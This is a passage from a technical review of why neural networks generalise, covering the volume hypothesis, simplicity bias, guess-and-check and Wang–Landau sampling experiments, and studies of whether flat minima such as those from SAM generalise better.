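Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, and the distribution would eventually depend only on the loss. The noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions, so it does not have this effect. Scherlis and Belrose use the example to argue against the Bayesian version. The example does not count against the basin version, because every starting point ends in the same bowl.

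### Simplicity bias

Whether the majority version is plausible depends on which functions random weights tend to produce. A simple example is a single ReLU unit with an input weight and an output weight, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If the input weight is negative, the unit outputs zero for every positive input, whatever the output weight. Half of all weight settings therefore give the same constant function on positive inputs, and the other half are divided among all the sloping lines.

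The same tendency is much stronger in larger networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that random weights produce some functions with a probability many orders of magnitude higher than others. A function's probability falls roughly exponentially as it becomes more complex, meaning that it takes longer to describe. This pattern is called simplicity bias. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues reported a similar decline, and found that the bias weakened and generalisation got worse in "chaotic" networks, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

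Random weights tend to produce simple functions, but this simplicity bias does not show that SGD finds simple functions for the same reason. Mingard and colleagues argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks.

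If the correct function is simple, simplicity bias guarantees that random solutions generalise. Let p be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the correct function. All such weights fit the training examples, so at least a fraction p of weight space fits them. A network with test error e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. On average, then, networks that fit the examples but have a test error of e or more take up at most a fraction (1 − e)ⁿ of weight space. The chance that a randomly chosen solution is this bad is therefore at most (1 − e)ⁿ/p. To keep the chance below δ, it is enough that

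e = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

With 300 examples, δ = 0.05 and p of one in a million, the test error is at most 5.6%. If p is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the bound rises to 78%, and lowering it to 7.8% takes 3,000 examples. As with PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee depends on how probable the solution was before anyone saw the data.

Pakman and colleagues therefore object that the volume hypothesis only restates simplicity bias. Whether a region generalises well depends on the correct labels for new examples, which the training set does not determine. Changing those labels can make a good region bad without changing its volume. Simplicity bias, by contrast, is a property of the architecture and the distribution of the weights. In their view, good solutions occupy a large volume because of simplicity bias.

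The objection is convincing against the majority version. The Bayesian and basin versions also claim that training is more likely to end in larger regions, which simplicity bias does not imply. Even if simplicity bias were strong, SGD could still end mostly in small regions.

### Guess and check

The most direct test of the majority version is an algorithm called guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that the resulting networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD when the training set was small.

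The experiments used LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. The network was large enough to fit the training examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so fitting them did not guarantee good test accuracy. The random networks still did much better than linear models.

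Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random guessing would get 32 two-class labels all right about once in 4 billion attempts. For 600 labels with ten classes, the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. A network's simplicity bias can raise these odds, but not enough to make the method feasible on large datasets.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random weights near the best ones found so far. Both found networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because neither search samples weight space evenly.

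The comparison by Chiang and colleagues also depended on grouping networks by training loss. Most networks from guess and check had a higher loss than those from SGD, even though both classified every training example correctly. Among networks with similar loss, the two methods had similar test accuracy. They report that SGD did much better without the grouping.

### The objections of Peleg and Hein

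Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the apparent match to how the SGD networks were initialised. The initial weights lay between −1 and 1, which is large for this network and makes its outputs large. Once such a network classifies an example correctly, it is often so confident that the loss and its gradient are almost zero. If the two classes' scores differ by 20, the gradient with respect to that difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. SGD then hardly changes the weights, even if the class boundary passes close to the training examples.

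The table gives the average test accuracy of 2,000 LeNet networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The standard starting weights are smaller in layers with more inputs. Changing this scale has little effect on guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class scores highest.

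Grouping networks by loss could still be justified if SGD and guess and check generalised equally well at the same loss. There is little overlap to compare, because properly initialised SGD reaches losses that guess and check rarely reaches. Peleg and Hein also stopped SGD after one epoch, when its losses were similar to those of the random networks. The SGD networks still had higher test accuracy within each loss group.

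In another experiment, Peleg and Hein used solutions from guess and check as starting points for SGD. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary starting weights. They conclude that the functions SGD finds take up only a small part of the zero-error volume.

This is strong evidence against the majority version if "generalises well" means as well as SGD. But random solutions still beat chance, which is 50%, by 32.8 percentage points, compared with 46.3 for SGD. Volume could therefore account for much of the generalisation in this task, and SGD for the large remainder.

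Peleg and Hein also dispute how to compare losses between networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its decisions, so the loss needs to be normalised. Chiang and colleagues divide the network's output by the product of its layers' norms, where a norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm can greatly overestimate how much a wide layer amplifies its input. For example, a layer of 100 units that copies its input has a norm of 10, even though it doesn't amplify the input at all.

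Peleg and Hein instead divide the network's output by its steepest slope at any training or test image. The result is roughly related to an image's distance from the class boundary. Wider random networks have higher test accuracy at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' normalised loss, but lower test accuracy at a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's.

Average test accuracy avoids this problem because it needs no normalisation. In a small ResNet, a plain fully connected network and LeNet, greater width clearly improved the accuracy of SGD solutions but made little difference to solutions found by guess and check. The chance that random weights fit the training data also stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore comes from SGD. Adding layers made random solutions less accurate and made SGD solutions either less accurate or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute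 this to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Larger training sets require a method that can measure the volume of solutions without relying on random draws to find them. The method needs to measure the density of states g(A, Q), which is the number or volume of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If a network has N weights and each can only be −1 or 1, g(A, Q) is a count, and the counts for all pairs of accuracies add up to 2ᴺ.

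Counting weight settings one by one is infeasible even for small networks. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that checking every setting of 100 binary weights would take more than 10¹³ years at one setting per nanosecond. They instead use Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics. They apply it only to the training loss, so their results do not show how well the networks generalise.

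Pakman and colleagues apply the same method to both accuracies:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set all visit counts to zero, and choose a factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few weights and compute the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise return to the old weights.
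4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to its visit count.
5. When all pairs have been visited about equally often, reset the counts and replace f by its square root.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until f is almost exactly 1.

The acceptance rule makes the search favour accuracies that few weight settings have. Suppose a million settings have a test accuracy of 60% and ten have 90%. With the correct values of g, the search visits each of the ten settings 100,000 times as often as each of the million, so it spends equal time at the two accuracies.

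At first the estimate of g is wrong, so the search spends too long at common accuracies. Step 4 then raises the estimate for those accuracies, which makes the search less likely to return to them. These corrections are large and crude early on, but as f approaches 1 they become small enough for the estimate to settle.

### Random solutions that beat trained networks

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used Wang–Landau sampling on networks with continuous weights. The task was to separate two classes of points on a spiral, with 20 training points per class. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and at most 258 weights, each limited to a range that depended on the layer's width.

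SGD reaches a lower training loss than typical zero-error solutions do, so this test removes that advantage by comparing networks at the same loss. Zhang compared the average test accuracy of all the weight settings with a given loss to that of 100 networks trained to the same loss with the Adam optimiser. The random solutions were more accurate in all eight set-ups, averaging 83 to 87% versus 71 to 78% for the trained networks.

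*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang and colleagues, *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) extended this work to larger training sets. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of volume. As Pakman and colleagues describe it, the study combines Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which uses gradients to move efficiently through continuous weight space. In many of the classification and regression models, the weights that filled the most volume at low training loss had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully optimised SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

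These results support the majority version, while Peleg and Hein's contradict it. Pakman and colleagues suggest that training set size explains the difference, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. Zhang's spiral had only 40 training points, so the number of examples cannot fully explain it. But 40 points cover a two-dimensional spiral much more thoroughly than 32 images cover the ways of drawing a digit.

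### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

To test their explanation, Pakman and colleagues measured the density of states for networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images. The images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes. Every weight was either −1 or 1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer had 76,282, and a wider one had 151,862.

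They divided the accuracies into overlapping ranges and ran a separate search in each, occasionally swapping networks between searches. With 300 or 600 images, each measurement took 274 to 645 hours. They then found the test accuracy at which zero-error solutions were most common. The number of solutions falls so rapidly on either side of this accuracy that a random solution would almost certainly be close to it.

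For comparison, they trained the same networks by SGD and by full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. Each table cell lists the test accuracies of random solutions, SGD and full-batch gradient descent, in that order.

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 / 58.7% | 66.6 / 78.3 / 83.2% | 75.0 / 81.7 / 88.5% |
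| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 / 55.2% | 70.5 / 77.0 / 78.8% | 72.9 / 80.0 / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 / 59.5% | 68.7 / 83.6 / 84.1% | 77.1 / 87.3 / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 / 58.8% | 62.1 / 69.4 / 76.5% | 67.3 / 75.7 / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 / 53.6% | 61.5 / 67.6 / 72.8% | 65.6 / 72.4 / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 / 61.2% | 62.0 / 76.9 / 77.5% | 68.1 / 79.8 / 79.6% |

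For the base network on MNIST, SGD's lead in test accuracy over random solutions shrank from 27.4 percentage points with 30 training examples to 11.7 with 300 and 6.7 with 600. Random solutions also differed less from one another in test accuracy as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of solutions becomes more important as data increase.

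The evidence for a steady decline is weaker than this example suggests. SGD's lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 it grew in three of them, by at most 1.1 points, which is well within the variation between SGD runs. Against full-batch gradient descent, the lead grew in only one case, but it was still 13.5 points for the base network on MNIST with 600 examples.

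Part of the decline may also arise because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for a gap as both methods improve. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether random solutions are catching up on MNIST therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference in accuracy or as a ratio of errors.

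With 600 examples, only 1% of the MNIST training set, SGD was still ahead by 6.7 to 11.7 points. The gap might close with more examples, or it might stop shrinking before then. The random solutions only had to classify every training example correctly, whereas gradient training keeps lowering the loss after that. This difference in loss, rather than a preference for small regions, may explain some of the remaining gap.

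Ordinary gradient descent cannot train binary weights, because it moves weights by small amounts. Pakman and colleagues instead used BinaryConnect, which keeps continuous weights during training but uses only their signs to compute the network's outputs. Networks with continuous weights trained by SGD may reach a different test accuracy, and their density of states may differ too. Pakman and colleagues say they aim to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

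### Proofs about random solutions

Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that random solutions generalise if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, describe the argument and extend it. Suppose a network of width w gives the correct labels, and we draw a network of width W and depth D at random. In each layer of the large network, w units can copy the small network while the others output zero. The weights leading out of those other units then have no effect, so they can take any value.

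Of the roughly W² weights between two layers, only about wW need suitable values. If each weight has q possible values, the probability that a random draw gives a copy of the small network is therefore at least about q^(−wWD). Putting this in the earlier bound for random solutions gives a test error of roughly

[wWD ln q + ln(1/δ)] / n.

With w = 10, W = 100, D = 5 and q = 16, about 139,000 examples guarantee a test error below 10%. If all W²D weights needed particular values, the guarantee would require about 1.4 million. The bound still increases with the width W, so it limits how much extra width can harm random solutions but does not explain why extra width would help.

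The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the small network reproduces them exactly, and that each weight comes from a finite set of values. The last assumption is important because exact copies of the small network have zero volume when weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang let each weight vary within a narrow interval around its value in the small network. They show that if these changes have little effect on the output, a similar bound holds for continuous weights in a limited range. In general, this bound is larger by a factor that grows with the small network's depth.

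Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. Their proof adds a few units that correct the small network's output at the wrongly labelled examples and leave its predictions almost unchanged elsewhere. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound no longer approaches zero and is roughly proportional to that share times the width W. With a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels, this product is 1, so the bound is informative only for narrower networks or very few wrong labels. They acknowledge that networks are not realistically trained by choosing a solution uniformly at random.

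In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove a result that counts against the majority version. They study matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies several matrices together, with or without a non-linear function between them, to recover an unknown matrix from limited information. In this setting, random solutions generalise worse as the network gets wider, and gradient descent is provably better than guess and check. However, random solutions generalise better as the network gets deeper.

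The experiments also disagree about how size affects random solutions:

| Study | Task | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Two classes of images, compared at equal normalised loss | Better | Not reported |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, average accuracy | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang | Spiral, perfect training accuracy | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, binary weights | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
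| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

Chiang and colleagues disagree with Peleg and Hein because they chose different normalisations. The other studies differ simultaneously in data, architecture and permitted weights, so nobody can yet say which of these determines whether good solutions fill a larger share of the volume in larger networks.

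## Whether flatter minima generalise better

Most tests of the claim that flatter minima generalise better compare the sharpness of trained networks with their test error. Networks can differ in sharpness because of the optimiser, the data, or regularisation (methods such as weight decay that are meant to improve performance on new data). Whether the flatter networks have lower test error depends on which of these the researchers varied.

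### Batch size

Large batches let many processors share the work of computing each gradient, but networks trained with them often do worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) investigated whether the shape of the minima was the cause. They trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and two collections of small images, comparing batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, until the loss stopped improving.

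To measure sharpness, they search for the highest loss reachable when each weight w can move by up to ε(|w| + 1). They divide the rise in loss by one plus the original loss and multiply by 100. The table uses ε = 0.001 and lists the small-batch result first in each cell.

| Data and network | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0 / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Speech, fully connected | 64.0 / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
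| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0 / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2 / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6 / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1 / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower accuracy in all six cases, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold in the MNIST network, which lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but only ninefold in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, which lost 3.1 points. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions and was relatively flat in most others, so the volumes of large-batch and small-batch minima may differ less than these figures suggest.

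Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. To explore this, they trained networks with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs that switched after only a few epochs still ended in sharp minima and generalised no better than runs that used large batches throughout.

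Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. With 50,000 images, an epoch takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) highlights Keskar and colleagues' brief remark that small-batch training ends farther from the starting weights. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to the number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. It also reports training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, using a higher learning rate that was phased in gradually.

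If the number of updates causes the gap, sharpness may be a side effect. This fits one of Keskar and colleagues' own results, in which data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and two other remedies narrowed the gap but left the minima relatively sharp.

### Correlations across many networks

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many possible measures of generalisation on a large set of networks trained with different settings on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in that study. Some older measures correlated with it in the opposite direction to the one expected, including the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a type of network can label in every possible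 way. Also in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the study's protocol could hide a measure's failures, and argued that a measure should predict generalisation under different conditions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the correlation survives in larger, more modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures changes relative to the size of the weights, to avoid the rescaling objection. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and always measured sharpness on the same unaltered training examples. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

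τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

A pair of networks counts as ranked the same way if the sharper network has the higher test error. A value of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are ranked this way, and a value of 0 means half are.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers, all trained from scratch on ImageNet but with different amounts of weight decay, augmentation and other regularisation. They searched for the worst change to the weights on groups of 256 images, letting each weight change by at most 0.2% of its own size. Over the 1,540 pairs of networks, τ was close to zero or negative. They still found no clear positive correlation after normalising the networks' outputs so that confidence alone could not lower the sharpness.

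They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned existing image and language models. Overall, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. A higher learning rate was associated with better generalisation on some tasks and worse on others, so the correlation between sharpness and generalisation also varied by task. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on data that differed from the training data.

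These results count against a general correlation, but worst-case sharpness reflects curvature only near a minimum. Elsewhere, a small uphill step of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ times the slope, while curvature contributes in proportion to ρ², so the slope dominates. A network trained on heavily altered images may not be at a minimum of the loss on the original images, so its adaptive sharpness may depend more on the slope than on curvature.

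### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Comparing finished networks cannot show whether seeking flatness helps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the search for flatness into training. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a fixed distance r, to w + r·g/|g|. This approximates the point of highest loss within that distance.
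3. Compute the gradient at the new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the new gradient.

SAM therefore needs two gradients per update instead of one.

The two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how this can lead to a flatter minimum. Suppose training starts at (2, 0.6), with r = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is (0.24, 0.80), so SAM moves uphill to (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is (0.57, 1.67). Subtracting a tenth of that second gradient from the original weights gives (1.94, 0.43), on the other side of the valley. The next update crosses back to (1.97, 0.57).

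Ordinary gradient descent from the same start stops at about (1.97, 0.51), where the gradient is zero. SAM keeps crossing the valley because its second gradient comes from a point farther up the slope. Each crossing brings the two weights slightly closer in size, so they move gradually towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured how SAM affects test accuracy and sharpness in ResNet18. They trained ten networks per setting, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders in every setting. The table gives each result without SAM first, then with SAM. A higher relative flatness value means a sharper minimum.

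| Data and other regularisation | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 72.0 / 79.4% | 35 / 75 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 72.1 / 80.2% | 60 / 89 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 88.6 / 90.8% | 2,903 / 4,971 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 53.0 / 55.6% | 32 / 124 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay | 52.1 / 54.3% | 137 / 360 |
| CIFAR-100, augmentation | 69.7 / 70.5% | 2,767 / 4,197 |

SAM improved accuracy in every row, by 0.8 to 8.1 points, but it also made the minima sharper by this measure. Fan and colleagues had found larger regions with SAM, though they measured volume and used other networks. Whether SAM makes minima sharper or flatter can also depend on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM without other regularisation raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds when all the weights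 grow or shrink together.

Mason-Williams and colleagues point out that SAM makes the loss robust to one particular nearby change in the weights, so a network trained with SAM may still be sharp by broader measures.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that lower sharpness fully explains SAM's gains. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) describes a 2023 study of two-layer ReLU networks by Wen and colleagues, who measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They found cases where flat minima can generalise badly but SAM still does well in experiments. If some minima in a landscape generalise well and others that are equally flat generalise badly, flatness cannot be what leads SAM to the good ones.

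Their example uses the XOR problem, where every input is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether two inputs agree. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) explain that the proof requires each training example to be a corner of the set of examples. A single ReLU unit can then respond to only one example, which lets the network memorise the examples one by one.

### Sharpness and the learned function

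Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, rather than how well it generalises. Their clearest evidence comes from a task with two classes of points on concentric circles. They moved the inner circle closer to the outer one in steps and trained 100 small networks at each distance. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but two measures of sharpness, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, rose as the gap narrowed. Huang and colleagues had inferred a similar effect from their ring task without measuring it.

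When Mason-Williams and colleagues randomised some of the labels instead, the class boundaries became irregular, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can therefore come from memorising wrong labels or from a correct boundary that has to pass close to the data. The comparison between circles is consistent with the claim that flatter minima are better within one landscape, because changing the distance between the circles changes the dataset and therefore the landscape.

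The image experiments keep the training images the same, but differences in training loss complicate the comparison. The CIFAR-10 networks classified almost all the training images correctly without augmentation, 99.0% with augmentation, and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, training accuracy was 99.9% without augmentation and 70.8% with augmentation alone.

A network that is less certain about its training images tends to be sharper, whatever its class boundaries look like. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The curvature is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Lower confidence could therefore explain much of the 84-fold increase in the relative flatness measure that augmentation caused on CIFAR-10.

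The direction of the correlation also depended on how Mason-Williams and colleagues grouped the networks. Flatter minima correlated strongly with smaller gaps between training and test accuracy among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling the groups made sharper networks look better, because regularisation usually raised both sharpness and accuracy. Weight decay alone was an exception, as it made the CIFAR minima sharper without improving test accuracy. Greater sharpness was therefore not enough to improve generalisation either.

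### Training networks to be sharp

Han and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards sharpness, the opposite of what SAM does. With this term used throughout training, a ResNet reached about 60% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% without it. A vision transformer reached 38% instead of 43% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

In other runs, they removed the term partway through training, and accuracy then recovered to the normal level, much as in grokking. On CIFAR-10, where they removed it after 200 epochs, relative flatness fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 22,213 to 313. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment showed the same delay.

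Han and colleagues base their view that flatness may be necessary for generalisation on these results. The experiments show that the extra term does harm, but they don't show that sharpness causes it. The term conflicts with training because it has an effect only while predictions are uncertain, and training normally makes them more confident. Opazo's paired networks also showed that such a term can change a network's predictions in ways unrelated to its flatness. The standard regularisation that Han and colleagues introduced after removing the term could also have caused the recovery.

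These results do not support a fixed threshold for flatness, because a network with a high relative flatness value can still generalise well. Mason-Williams and colleagues' network with augmentation had a relative flatness of 2,903 and 88.6% test accuracy, while Han and colleagues' sharpened network had a lower value and much lower accuracy. The two groups used different code and training methods, so the values are only roughly comparable.

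Han and colleagues also tracked a small transformer during ordinary grokking on modular arithmetic. Relative flatness, which is lower for flatter solutions, stayed high while the network memorised the training examples and dropped sharply when it began to generalise. Fan and colleagues measured volume on a similar task and found that the solution became sharper, as the region shrank steadily before and during generalisation. Relative flatness covers a single layer and falls as confidence rises, which may explain part of the disagreement.

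Rewarding flatness during training has helped less than penalising it has hurt. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for low relative flatness did not substantially improve accuracy. They suggest that SGD already finds flat minima, which would leave little to gain. If so, relative flatness would be more useful for diagnosing networks than for training them.

### Flat minima that generalise badly

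Schliserman and colleagues prove that flatness can fail to predict generalisation even in convex problems, where all minima form one connected region. They use a very strict definition, under which a minimum is flat only if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it.

In their construction, each example is a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each of 2ⁿ weights, where n is the number of training examples. An example penalises a large value of weight i only if its digit i is 1. Each digit has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being zero in all n training examples, so with 2ⁿ digits there is about a 63% chance that at least one digit is zero in all of them. The corresponding weight can then be large without affecting the training loss, but about half of all new examples penalise it.

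To make this bad solution flat, Schliserman and colleagues add one more weight and measure the combined size of all the weights that an example penalises. The loss is zero when this size is at most ρ, so the training loss is zero everywhere within distance ρ of the bad solution. Setting the extra weight to ρ and all the others to zero gives a solution that generalises perfectly, because its loss is zero on every possible example. This solution is also sharp by their definition, because any increase in the extra weight raises the training loss.

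The sharp solution lies on the edge of the same flat region that contains the bad one. Because the loss is convex, a straight line between any two points with loss below a cutoff stays below that cutoff. The star domain is therefore the same around both solutions, and so is the local volume in terms of the loss. In this example, neither a minimum's distance from the edge of its region nor the size of that region guarantees a low test error.

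In problems of this kind, a version of SAM that finds the exact point of highest loss nearby can converge to a flat minimum that generalises badly. Ordinary SAM can also generalise badly, and it can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. Gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in the same setting.

These are worst cases, with specially built losses and particular step sizes and search distances. They also need more than 2ⁿ weights for n training examples, a number with over 15,000 digits when n is 50,000. Some flat minima in the construction generalise well, and Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether all of them could generalise badly.

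### Confident mistakes under the logistic loss

*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) gives a less artificial counterexample. Qiao and Wang study networks with one input and one hidden layer, and measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Earlier work had proved that, for squared error, flat solutions of this kind cannot overfit noisy labels. Qiao and Wang show that this is not true for the logistic loss, the two-class version of the usual classification loss.

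They take n equally spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and build a network that outputs γ for one class and −γ for the other. Up to a constant factor, its largest eigenvalue is at most

(n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ).

For 100 examples, this is about 0.0004 at γ = 20 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30. The network has memorised every label, including the wrong ones, but its minimum becomes flatter as γ grows. This happens because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more certain, while the weights grow much more slowly. Unlike the solution in the rescaling objection, this one generalises badly.

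Flatness does help generalisation under further conditions. Qiao and Wang consider solutions at which the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Gradient descent is unstable at sharper minima. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step.

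The guarantee assumes that the labels are random, with probabilities given by a sufficiently regular function of the input. The network's outputs must be bounded, its weights must grow more slowly than the number of examples, n, and it must fit the relevant training examples at least as well as the true function does. The guarantee applies only in the interior of the region where the true function leaves the label uncertain. There, apart from constants, the excess test loss falls at least as fast as n^(−2/5), which is close to the best possible rate. Ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

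The conditions exclude the memorising network, whose confidence has no limit. In Qiao and Wang's simulations with a constant learning rate, gradient descent did not end at memorising solutions, especially with more examples, but they do not prove that it reaches the good ones.

### When the flattest solutions generalise

The strongest positive theorem covers only the flattest solutions. Vardhan and colleagues study two-layer networks trained with squared error, and measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on only a few directions in input space (a multi-index model). There are as many training examples as input dimensions, and enough hidden units to fit every example exactly.

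To account for rescaling, Vardhan and colleagues compare the flattest rescaled copy of each network. For ReLU networks in which each hidden unit's input weight vector has length 1, the trace of this copy is proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights. A network whose hidden units point in the wrong directions needs larger output weights to fit the labels, so it is sharper.

One theorem covers bad solutions whose hidden units are nearly unrelated to the directions that matter. In ReLU networks, rescaling cannot reduce their trace below about √n times the lower limit for any solution, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, even their flattest rescaled copies are therefore about 100 times sharper than that limit, ignoring constants and logarithms.

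A further theorem states that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises, if the labels come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction. The theorem also requires that a small network can reproduce the labels almost exactly and that the noise is tiny. For 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise's standard deviation must be below roughly 0.00007 when the labels vary on a scale of about 1.

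The theorem does not imply that a somewhat flatter network generalises better than a somewhat sharper one. It is consistent with the counterexamples of Wen and colleagues and of Schliserman and colleagues, which depend on inputs with only two possible values. Vardhan and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with it, but in one set of tasks, where the label depended on a single direction, the flattest solution for ReLU networks failed to generalise.

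### What changed besides flatness

The table sorts the experiments by what the researchers varied. In most cases they varied something other than flatness, and flatness was an outcome. SAM and the extra term from Han and colleagues were meant to change flatness directly.

| What varied | Role of flatness | Study | Did flatter networks generalise better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: batch size | Observed | Keskar and colleagues | Yes |
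| Optimiser: learning rate, batch size, momentum | Observed, as the LLC | Lau and colleagues | Yes |
| Optimiser: SAM | Manipulated | Fan and colleagues | Yes, modestly |
| Optimiser: SAM | Manipulated | Mason-Williams and colleagues | Mostly no, since SAM raised accuracy and usually sharpness |
| Regularisation | Observed | Andriushchenko and colleagues | No, or the reverse |
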